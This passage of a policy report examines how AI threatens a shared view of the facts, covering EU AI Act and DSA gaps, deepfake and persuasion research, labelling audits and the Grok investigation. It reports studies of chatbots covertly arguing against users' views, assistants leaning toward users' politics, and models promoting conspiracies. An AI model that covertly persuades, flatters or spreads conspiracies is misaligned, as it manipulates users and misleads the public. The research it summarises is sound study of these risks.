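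Other parts of the AI Act apply regardless of the model's size. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists manipulative or deceptive techniques among the practices that the Act has banned since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban applies only where the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and is likely to cause significant harm, so it does not cover honest but very effective persuasion. The Act also classes AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, but the duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027. The law therefore covers this campaign through its rules on how people use AI, not its rules on systemic risk.

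The assistant is harder to judge. If it changed the mind of one user in 200 on some question, that would be five million people. The AI Act does mention reach, but only in the condition about market impact, and the risk must still be specific to advanced capabilities. This risk may not be, because an older model with a similar slant would probably shift the same users about as much. The Code's mandatory list would settle whether the shift counts as a systemic risk only if the company, or someone else, wanted it.

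The DSA fits better because it explicitly covers risks to public debate and elections and does not limit them to the most advanced services. But it applies only to services that count as very large platforms or search engines. Hacker and colleagues report that the Commission was considering whether to designate ChatGPT's search function. Under a recital of the AI Act, once a model is part of a designated service, its provider is presumed to have met the corresponding AI Act duties unless a significant systemic risk appears that the DSA does not cover. Most of the protection would then depend on the quality of the DSA assessment, which would have to examine the model and the platform together because a slight slant in the model's answers matters much more when a billion people see it.

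Supervision of the assistant is less of a problem. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office oversees systems that a model's own provider builds, as well as systems built into very large platforms. This case therefore has a regulator, even where nobody has a clear duty to assess the shift.

The ministry has the least protection. A tax authority, for example, might rebuild its casework around one company's model and let go the staff who knew the old system, then see the supplier double its price five years later. The AI Act's high-risk rules might apply to particular tasks and would require accuracy and human oversight in each, but they would not require anyone to check whether the ministry could still change supplier. Of the four cases, this is the closest to a true gap in scope, at least among laws written for AI and platforms.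 Procurement and competition law may offer some help.

### What would close the question

Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret "specific". The question would most likely reach the court through a provider challenging a designation or a fine, and that provider would argue for a narrow reading. People who want a wider reading would find it harder to reach the court because, as Smuha argues about societal harm, EU law relies on injured individuals to bring cases, and here each individual may have little to claim.

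Revising the Code could be quicker. The drafters could move concentration of power or democratic processes to the mandatory list, though a company could still object that the Act's definition does not cover them. The Commission does not seem to be in a hurry. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note in which the Commission prioritized reviewing the compute threshold and set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk and on codes of practice. Similarly, from January 2027 a California state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", but the law does not require it to review the definition of "catastrophic risk". By contrast, New York's new AI office can recommend any change to the RAISE Act from 2028.

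Hacker and colleagues would amend the AI Act itself to define systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models or the EU market, and to state separately which companies have duties. Lawmakers could still limit those duties by training computation, benchmark scores, release date or company size. Separating the two would make the purpose of these limits clear, since a legislature may have good reasons to spare a small company the cost of a risk assessment even if its model poses a systemic risk. Supporters of narrow rules could accept this change because it need not increase the number of regulated companies, but they would probably still resist a longer list of harms for those companies to address.

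The AI Office could provide some useful evidence without a change in the law, because signatories already give it their frameworks and their reports on each model. It could publish how many signatories have identified any systemic risk beyond the four specified ones, and what reasons the others gave for dropping concentration of power or risks to democratic processes. OpenAI's published framework lists no fifth risk. If the other signatories' documents don't either, the longer list has had little effect, and people who want those risks covered will have to change the text.

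## How much AI is damaging shared reality

How much the holes in these definitions matter depends on how much harm AI is doing to people's shared view of the facts. The evidence seems contradictory, partly because the phrase covers five different mechanisms:

- **Believed fakes.** People take a forged recording, image or article for a real one.
- **Dismissed evidence.** People reject a real recording because it might be a forgery. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron call the advantage this gives to anyone the recording incriminates the "liar's dividend".
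- **Persuasion by conversation.** A chatbot argues people out of their views.
- **Agreeable assistants.** A personal assistant confirms what its user already thinks.
- **Common models.** Many people get their answers from the same few models, and so pick up the same mistakes and the same ways of framing a question.

Researchers have tested persuasion in experiments on thousands of people, but have barely measured what common models do to public debate.

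### Fakes that people believe

Most of the evidence on AI fakes comes from elections. Before the 2024 elections, a vice-president of the European Commission compared deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb. There were some incidents, including the fake Biden phone calls in New Hampshire and an AI-made image of Taylor Swift endorsing Donald Trump. But the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no significant evidence that AI had altered results, according to *The AI Election Panic*, published by Tech Policy Press.

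The US midterms of November 2026 were a larger test. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that spending on AI-generated political ads rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million. One ad showed James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon, but he still won. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), and many of them lost.

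These results are weak evidence about deception. Nobody assigned the ads to districts at random, so the Republicans might have done better or worse without them. Many of the ads were also not meant to fool anyone. One showed several Democrats in ancient armour inside a Trojan horse. A Texan programmer told KPBS that he remembered only how fake the AI ads looked.

Foreign governments mostly failed to find an audience. The analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from one another, CNA reports. An Iranian operation got further by inventing journalists. Its operatives used ChatGPT to create seven of them and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets, some of which published them, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). OpenAI eventually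 detected the operation and stopped it.

Chatbots are not yet much help in spotting fakes. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

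### Real evidence that people dismiss

During the 2024 campaign, a claim went viral that photographs of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris had to be fake because the side of her plane did not reflect the crowd. The Atlantic Council (2024), a US think tank, explained that thousands of people had been there and that the plane was angled away from them.

Such denials do not always work. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines how people on social media responded to several disputed recordings from Sudan. A public figure named Ardol had dismissed one as AI-made, hinting that the militia leader heard in it was dead. Investigations showed that the recording was authentic. Only 1.9% of the responses accepted Ardol's claim, while actual deepfakes deceived a larger share.

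People who comment on a post may differ from those who only read it, so the 1.9% is a rough guide. The commenters' reasons are more informative. Most thought the recording was too sophisticated to be AI-generated because it contained insider jokes and local slang. That was a sensible test at the time, but it becomes less reliable as models improve, so the same denial might convince more people today.

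### Persuasion by conversation

In February 2026, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reported that AI-generated content could be as effective as human writing at influencing people in experiments. Four months later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reported that AI was more persuasive than expert humans, based on four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

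In the experiments on political views, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. In the first experiment, the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, researched them for about eight paid hours, and could win £1,000.

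| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in views compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

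AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much was false. This is more worrying for shared reality than the size of the shift in opinion, because it means that a debate can change minds without bringing anyone closer to the facts.

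For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models shifted beliefs substantially in both directions, and arguing against the theories was not consistently more persuasive than arguing for them. But later corrections reversed the false beliefs, and instructing a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

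The same skill can therefore restore agreement on facts. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments with 1,514 Americans who believed conspiracy theories about the 2024 attempt on Trump's life or the 2025 killing of activist Charlie Kirk. A chatbot built to question such theories could counter them within days or weeks of the event, when even investigators knew little.

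Other studies also found that AI can persuade people, but their results differ on how much conversation adds. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign ads in experiments with 19,145 people. In an earlier study of real candidates, chats of about six minutes moved support in the US by nearly 4 points out of 100, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. But Argyle and co-authors (2025) found that neither conversation nor tailoring a message to the reader was much more persuasive than a single generic message.

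When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders.

In all these experiments, people had agreed to discuss the topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) examines what happens when they have not. The researchers gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

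The covert arguments shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation shifted views by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

This is the best evidence so far against the fear that a slanted assistant could covertly persuade its users, but it has limits. If the three groups were about the same size, a simple comparison of two of them has a margin of error of roughly 0.09 standard deviations, so the true covert effect could be zero or several times larger than the estimate. Adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow that margin. The chatbot also argued about only one policy, which users may seldom have raised, so a small effect could mean either that they resisted the arguments or that they saw very few of them.

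### Assistants that agree with their users

Researchers at Princeton tested whether ChatGPT leans towards its users' politics (*After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for*, CITP Blog, 2026). They recruited people in five states with close Senate races and sent the same election questions through each person's account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of the user switched on and twice with it off. Two AI models rated the slant of every answer, with no information about which setting produced it.

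Among 160 users tested before the election, ChatGPT's personalised answers were closer to users' own leanings. Among 167 tested afterwards, the answers leaned towards the user's party by 0.08 standard deviations, a difference that could be due to chance. ChatGPT also seldom said which candidate was better. It did so in 2 of 576 answers before the election and in 34 of 616 afterwards, when voting was over.

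The Princeton audits measured what ChatGPT wrote but didn't test whether it changed anyone's beliefs. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers instructed a model to strengthen or weaken people's views on subjects such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no sign that they made anyone more confident.

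That counts against the idea that agreement hardens opinion, one of the seven failures that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe. It does not rule the idea out, because an assistant that agrees with someone every day for three years may have effects that a few conversations do not. Lower confidence could help shared reality if people become more willing to check claims, or harm it if they conclude that nothing can be checked.

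### Many people using the same few models

The evidence is thinnest on the effects of many people using the same AI models, especially on whether this narrows public debate, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect. Accuracy audits address the simpler question of how often the models are wrong.

*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarises an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton. Most models answered questions about when, where and how to vote, and who may vote, accurately about 92 to 95% of the time, but they were less accurate in Spanish than in English or Chinese. Voting rules are a fairly easy subject because an official source usually publishes the right answer. News of a disputed event has no such source, so models are probably less accurate about news in general than about voting rules.

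Relatively few people depend on chatbots for election information so far. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults had used one for this purpose. If each of them asked one question about voting and 5 to 8% of the answers were wrong, chatbots would have misinformed between 0.4% and 0.64% of adults. That would be a serious failure in a close race, particularly if the errors mostly affected Spanish speakers.

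Errors in a widely used model are harder to notice than errors in one newspaper, because a rival paper will often have the correct version. Different models may also draw on the same sources. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a Denver-area transit board who found that chatbots did not recognise the office as real. The candidate set up profiles of everyone in the race on Ballotpedia, an election website, so that chatbots would recognise the contest. In Scotland, a chatbot invented a candidate.

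A company can also change which sources its chatbot cites for all users at once. In the Princeton audit, 78% of ChatGPT's answers to requests for voting advice before the midterms cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information, but about a week after the election, none did. The change may have had a good reason, but no single newspaper editor could alter what so many people read in the same week.

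### The sceptics' case

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that people who fear AI's effect on elections focus on the supply of false stories and neglect the demand for them. The internet already holds more false stories than anyone can read. People who read them usually seek out ones that fit their beliefs or express a grievance they already have. On this view, a million more fakes would change little, because the people who believe such stories already had enough of them and other people will not see the new ones.

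Simon and Altay add that a lie does not need to be well made to be believed, and an old photograph with a false caption can be enough. Who shares it matters more, so a blurred video from the BBC will convince more people than a perfect one from a stranger. They think politicians' willingness to lie did far more damage in 2024 than AI did.

They also cite a long record of failed political persuasion. One review of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. When researchers removed political ads from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks in 2020, they found no change in those people's knowledge, polarisation or turnout.

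Several newer results support Simon and Altay. Argyle's results fit their doubts about tailored messages. Velez and colleagues found only a tiny effect when people had not chosen the conversation. Campaigns that used AI to text voters mostly got no answer. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one in which 1.7% of the targeted voters responded.

Tadepalli also argues, less convincingly, that if the AI ads had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls, since they bought most of the ads. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But polls can be wrong for many reasons, and a four-point error could easily hide a half-point gain for Republicans from the ads.

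Two results weaken the sceptics' case. The first is that people who do pay attention are easier to persuade than the history of political advertising suggested. Simon accepts this in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), and now bases the sceptical case on how hard it is to get people's attention and change their views permanently. The second result, the Iranian stories, challenges Simon and Altay's expectation that trusted outlets will protect their readers because publishing a lie would ruin their reputation. This expectation assumes that the outlets can recognise the lie, which a small newspaper with two editors may not be able to do.

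Existing distrust is a rival explanation for the damage, but it can also add to the damage AI does. People who distrust officials and reporters are less likely to believe them when they vouch for a genuine recording. Simon and Altay warn that alarm about AI could deepen that distrust. Telling voters to expect fakes everywhere makes it easier for a politician to dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

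### Why reach decides the answer

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide persuasion into two steps, in which a voter must receive an argument and then accept it. Most experiments measure only acceptance. Estimating the effect on a whole electorate means multiplying the effect on each person by the share of voters reached and by the share of the effect that lasts.

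Suppose an AI conversation moves people by 10 points, reaches 5% of voters, and a third of the effect remains on election day. The average moves by 10 × 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.17 points. Changing only the reach gives very different results:

| Share of voters reached | Where the figure comes from | Change in the average view |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | Replies to one firm's AI campaign texts | 0.04 points |
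| 5% | Assumption | 0.17 points |
| 8% | US adults who used chatbots for information on the 2026 election | 0.27 points |
| 49% | US adults who ever use chatbots | 1.6 points |

The 1.2% comes from CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, in which a Democratic firm reported over 3 million texts and over 35,000 conversations. The 49% comes from Pew Research Center's *Why Don't Some People Use Chatbots?* (2026). It is an upper limit because most of those people do not talk to chatbots about elections.

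Assuming that a third of the effect lasts is reasonable for a few weeks but probably too high for longer periods. If only 14% lasts, as Hackenburg and colleagues found after several months, a reach of 5% gives an average shift of 0.07 points and a reach of 49% gives 0.7 points. These are points on a scale of agreement, not shares of the vote. If two parties used equally persuasive chatbots to reach equal numbers of voters, their effects would roughly cancel out.

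An assistant that half the country uses would have no such opponent, and it could reach enough people to make up for a very weak effect. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the open conversation shifted answers to the yes-or-no question by 21 points, while eight weeks of covert argument shifted them by only 1. If 1.2% of voters had the open conversation, the total would move by 21 × 0.012, or 0.25 points. If 49% used the covertly slanted assistant, the total would move by 0.49 points, nearly twice as much.

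A campaign has to get each voter to talk to its chatbot, whereas the company that runs a popular assistant already has an audience. A weak slant in a widely used assistant therefore deserves more attention than a more persuasive chatbot that voters ignore, although nothing in the Princeton audits suggests that ChatGPT was covertly pushing voters.

### What experiments on individuals leave out

Even a perfect version of this calculation would cover only opinions. An experiment compares people who received something with people who did not, so it can't detect a harm that reaches both groups. Suppose fake recordings slow every trial in a country. Researchers who show fakes to half of their participants will find no difference in how long the two halves wait for a verdict, because both depend on the same courts.

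*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) describes how this could happen at the International Criminal Court. A commander who faces a video of an unlawful order may claim that someone cloned the voice. The claim can be useful even if the judges don't believe it, because someone may still have to investigate it.

In a hypothetical case with 200 genuine recordings, an expert needs 20 hours to authenticate each one. Authentication would take 100 hours if the defence challenged 5 recordings, and 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person, if it challenged 100. The court might reject every challenge and reach the right verdict, and a survey of public opinion would detect no change, but the defence would still have gained a year's delay, and prosecutors with small budgets might stop relying on video.

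The sceptics' arguments carry less weight here. Demand and attention limit what voters see, but a judge has to look at whatever the parties submit. Simon and Altay themselves name criminal trials as a setting where a forgery's quality is crucial. Election offices are in a similar position. Bode and Groome describe research showing that election officials regard public trust as their most valuable asset. These officials cannot control what AI systems generate about their work.

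It is much less clear that AI is already seriously damaging these institutions. The court example shows how harm could occur but doesn't measure how much has occurred.

### What would settle the dispute

The most useful missing number is how many people discuss politics with chatbots. Bode and Groome report that between 5% and 18% of queries in two collections of chatbot conversations were political. But one collection came from Grok and the other from people who had donated their ChatGPT conversations, so they may not represent ordinary users. AI companies could give independent researchers anonymised statistics on how many people discuss politics, how often, and which way the answers lean.

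Experiments on AI assistants need to be longer and larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.034 standard deviations, researchers would need about 13,600 people in each of two groups, before adjusting for participants' earlier views. They could give one group an assistant that tends to agree with its users and the other an assistant that doesn't, then track both groups' views on many topics for a year. If views still barely changed, it would be hard to argue that agreeable assistants harden people's opinions.

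Courts could record how often a party claims that a recording is AI-made, how long the check takes and what it finds. A rise in failed challenges to genuine recordings would indicate a liar's dividend, the advantage people gain from being able to dismiss real evidence as fake. To study whether using the same AI models makes people's arguments more alike, researchers could compare letters to newspapers or responses to public consultations from before and after people began using AI to write them, and survey the writers' beliefs separately.

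Shared reality itself also needs to be measured. Pollsters could ask people of opposing parties the same checkable questions each year, such as who won the last election or whether the local hospital is closing, and whose word they would accept if they disagreed. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would have to compare whole towns, for instance by funding AI-assisted local news in some randomly chosen towns and human reporters in others. If agreement held up equally well in both groups, that would be strong evidence for the sceptics' view. If it fell only where AI had replaced the reporters, AI would have damaged shared reality even if no resident had believed a fake.

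## Whether labelling, platform and election rules protect shared reality

Lawmakers and companies began to act before anyone had measured the damage well. They have relied mainly on marks that identify AI content, duties on large platforms, laws against election deepfakes, and voluntary pledges. Most of these measures target forged recordings and images, which are only one way AI could weaken a shared view of the facts.

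### How marks are supposed to reach the viewer

Provenance marking tells people, or their software, that AI made or altered a piece of content. Companies use three techniques:

| Technique | How it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Words or an icon on an image, or a spoken notice in a recording | Anyone can crop it or edit it out |
| Signed metadata | The camera or AI tool writes a record of the file's origin into the file, with a digital signature that exposes later changes to the record | A screenshot makes a new file without the record, and a platform may strip it when someone uploads the file |
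| Watermark | The tool alters pixels, sounds or word choices in a pattern that people don't notice but a detector can find | Heavy editing can destroy it, and often only the maker's own detector can read it |

The best-known signed metadata is Content Credentials, a standard run by the industry coalition C2PA. The record can name the camera, editing software or AI system used, but it is useless if social media platforms ignore it, according to a Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database. Because each technique fails in a different way, the EU's code on marking and labelling generally calls for AI providers to combine several layers of machine-readable marks, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

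The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that companies that provide generative AI must put machine-readable marks in the sound, images, video and text their systems produce. Organisations and professionals that use those systems, which the Act calls deployers, must add a label that people can see or hear when they publish a deepfake, and cannot rely on the hidden mark instead. Both duties began on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output.

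The voluntary code appears to have broad support. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the section for providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and 192 to the section for deployers. Signing gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies, while companies that don't sign must convince the authorities by other means.

### Where the marks get lost

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, has tested whether viewers see labels on AI content. In October 2025 it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content. The platforms labelled 169, about a third. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second test in March 2026, with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them,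 YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved.

Some marks fail because platforms do not check for the ones that AI companies use. IPTC, the press standards body whose metadata Meta uses, reports in *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's generator as AI-generated, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. They were not checking the field in which Meta had recorded the images' origin.

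A journalist who suspects a fake could check it directly if each AI company offered a working detector. Since 2 August 2026, California's AI Transparency Act has required companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users to offer one. Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 companies that month for *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised all the images its own generator had made.

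Patchy labelling also makes unlabelled pictures harder to interpret. Suppose a feed contains 100 real pictures and 100 AI-made ones, and 80 of the AI-made ones come from tools that add marks. A platform that labels 67% of those 80 will label 54, leaving 46 of the 100 AI-made pictures unlabelled. About a third of the 146 unlabelled pictures will be AI-made. At Instagram's rate, the share would be 89 out of 189, or nearly half. Viewers who took a missing label as a sign of authenticity would often be wrong.

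Both labelling audits took place before the new duties applied, so they measure what companies did voluntarily. Results should improve now that marking is compulsory, but only in the parts of the chain the law covers.

### Who does not have to label

Article 50 exempts personal use from its labelling requirement. If an advertising agency makes a deepfake of a candidate for a political party, it must label the video. A supporter who makes the same video and posts it for fun does not have to label it, as long as the activity earns no regular income. The tool must still add a hidden mark, though a supporter who runs an open model can switch the marking off.

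The platform that shows the video to a million people has no labelling duty under Article 50 either. The Irish law firm William Fry reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, companies that only pass on other people's AI content are not deployers, though the guidelines encourage them to preserve existing marks. The DSA lists prominent labels on deepfakes among the steps a very large platform may take to reduce risks, but the platform can choose other steps. Europe therefore requires the hidden mark but does not clearly require anyone to read it and show viewers the result. California will close this gap for its residents. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), duties on large platforms and device makers follow in 2027 and 2028, but only state authorities can enforce them.

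Text has a wider exemption. A deployer must label AI-written text that informs the public on matters such as politics or health, unless a person has reviewed its substance or an editor controls its publication. This spares newspapers from labelling every article that a chatbot helped draft. But stories like those the Iranian operation placed in small outlets would also need no label if an editor had read and believed them.

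Cameras that sign their recordings can help when genuine footage is dismissed as fake. If a politician says that AI made a video, a court or newsroom can check the signature from the camera that filmed it. This doesn't work for older cameras that can't sign recordings, and people may come to distrust genuine footage because it has no signature.

### What labels do to belief

An AI label indicates how a picture or text was made, but people usually want to know whether it is true. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made people rate a headline as less accurate whether it was true or false, and even when a human had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label.

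A label that lowers belief in everything does not help people agree on facts. If it cuts belief in false posts from 40% to 35% and in true ones from 60% to 55%, people become more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart.

Labels seem even less effective against AI-written arguments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, by Gallegos and colleagues (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an AI wrote it, some that a human expert did, and the rest nothing about its author. Most people who saw the AI label believed it, but the message changed their views about as much as it changed the views of people who saw no label. This is reasonable, since an argument can be good whoever wrote it.

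In experiments published in 2026, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky found that deepfake confessions still influenced many viewers who had read a warning, including some who believed the warning and so had no reason to treat the confession as evidence.

Labelling some items can also change how people read the rest. In a 2020 study, Pennycook and colleagues found that fact-checkers' warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without warnings, which they called the "implied truth effect". The study did not test AI labels, but viewers could similarly mistake unlabelled AI content for authentic content on platforms that miss a third or more of it.

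The best argument for marking is therefore that it would help specialists, who gain much more from it than ordinary viewers scrolling through a feed. Election officials, reporters and judges have the time and motive to check a file's origin, and a reliable mark would save them work.

### How platforms assess their own risks

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates platforms rather than individual posts. A very large platform must assess its systemic risks at least once a year, and again before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. It must also pay an independent auditor to check its compliance. If the European Commission suspects a breach, it can demand documents, inspect offices and order temporary measures, and it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

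Rules that make platforms assess their own risks let officials ask a platform to change how it ranks posts or tests a new tool, without deciding which lawful posts are true. The weakness is that the company writes the first account of those risks.

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) finds that generative AI appears throughout this year's reports, whereas most companies had treated it as an emerging threat the year before. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically, but it was unclear how many AI videos it had missed. Several companies also changed how they score risks, which makes it difficult to tell whether anything has improved.

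Scott and Jahangir report that many auditors declined to judge areas that regulators were already investigating, because they lacked access to the confidential evidence. For example, KPMG gave no opinion on TikTok's measures to protect minors, and Deloitte left out seven risks at Shein, an online marketplace. These audits therefore provide no outside scrutiny where regulators suspect a problem, at least until the investigation ends.

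Auditors sometimes contradict their clients. AliExpress, another marketplace, rated fraud on its service as "very low", but its auditor found that the company had not shown that its safeguards against illegal and suspected counterfeit goods were effective enough.

### Fines so far

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 after a two-year investigation, its first fine under the DSA. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that regulators considered X's blue checkmarks deceptive because they could expose users to scams and manipulation. The decision also covered advertising transparency and researchers' access to data, according to *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images* (The Brussels Times).

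These breaches matter for shared reality because a checkmark that anyone can buy makes it harder to know who is speaking, and researchers who cannot obtain data cannot measure how far a false story has spread. But the fine did not test the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

X has challenged the fine in the EU's General Court, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X, accusing the Commission of overreach. X has also made some concessions, and MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that in July the Commission approved X's plan to comply.

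Other cases concern harms that are easier to establish than damage to public debate. The Commission has fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission (2026) also announced a preliminary finding against TikTok in November. A preliminary finding is only an accusation, which the company can answer before the Commission decides.

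### Grok and the missing risk assessment

The investigation of Grok will test the DSA's duties on a generative AI tool. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could upload a photograph of a real person and ask the chatbot to undress that person. Vergnolle (2026) reports at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

The Commission opened the case in January 2026 to examine whether X had assessed Grok's risks and submitted a report before deploying it, as the DSA requires for such a large change. It also extended an older investigation to cover X's switch to a Grok-based system for recommending posts. The extension bears most directly on shared reality, because the recommendation system influences which claims millions of people see.

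Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. She concludes that X should have included all three versions of Grok, because each is either part of X's service or a related system. In one report, X rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". According to Scott and Jahangir, X's 2026 report discusses AI-made intimate images, but mostly as content that people create elsewhere and bring to the platform.

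More than ten months after opening the case, the Commission has not decided it. The British regulator Ofcom, which is investigating the same images under a different law, had gathered its evidence by October but had not issued even a provisional view. Ten months is not unusual for a DSA case, but the images spread much faster than that.

Vergnolle argues that if the Commission cannot enforce the DSA over child abuse material, which is plainly illegal, it has little hope with disinformation. The outcome also matters because, if X may leave out of its assessment a chatbot that it considers a separate service, so may any other platform, and nobody would have to examine what those chatbots tell people about an election.

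The AI Act has banned certain AI systems that make such images since 2 December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule when it had yet to enforce the old one. The ban does extend the law to small "nudification" apps, which the DSA's duties on very large platforms never covered, and to general image tools whose makers fail to take reasonable precautions against this use. For Grok on X, though, the main problem was an effectiveness gap, which a second law will not fix unless someone enforces it.

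### Which law leads when a platform contains an AI

A chatbot built into a social network falls under both the DSA and the AI Act. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act make the DSA's risk assessment, safeguards and audit the "first point of entry" when an AI system is, or is part of, a very large platform or search engine. The AI Office can still investigate later and penalise breaches of the AI Act.

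The Commission enforces both laws in these cases, so a company should not get opposite instructions from two regulators. Its staff can ask the AI Office for an opinion and must take earlier fines for the same conduct into account. But according to the recital that sets out this arrangement, the Commission may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Investigators who found a flaw in Grok during the DSA case might therefore have to request the same documents again under the AI Act.

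The order makes sense because the harm often depends on the model and the platform together. Hacker and colleagues note that critics of the DSA had already asked whether a platform must assess the whole service or only particular systems within it. If the company draws that boundary too narrowly, as Vergnolle thinks X did, the first point of entry leaves out the AI entirely.

### Election deepfake laws in court

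American lawmakers have mostly targeted the person who makes or spreads a fake. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* counts 26 states that prohibit some uses of generative AI to imitate political figures. Some of these laws ban deceptive content for a period before an election, while others allow it if it is labelled.

In 2024, California passed two of the most ambitious laws on deceptive election content. AB 2839 prohibited knowingly spreading materially deceptive content about candidates, election officials or voting equipment in the 120 days before an election, and it let recipients sue. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such material. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the laws in *Kohls v. Bonta*. X and the satirical website The Babylon Bee brought related claims.

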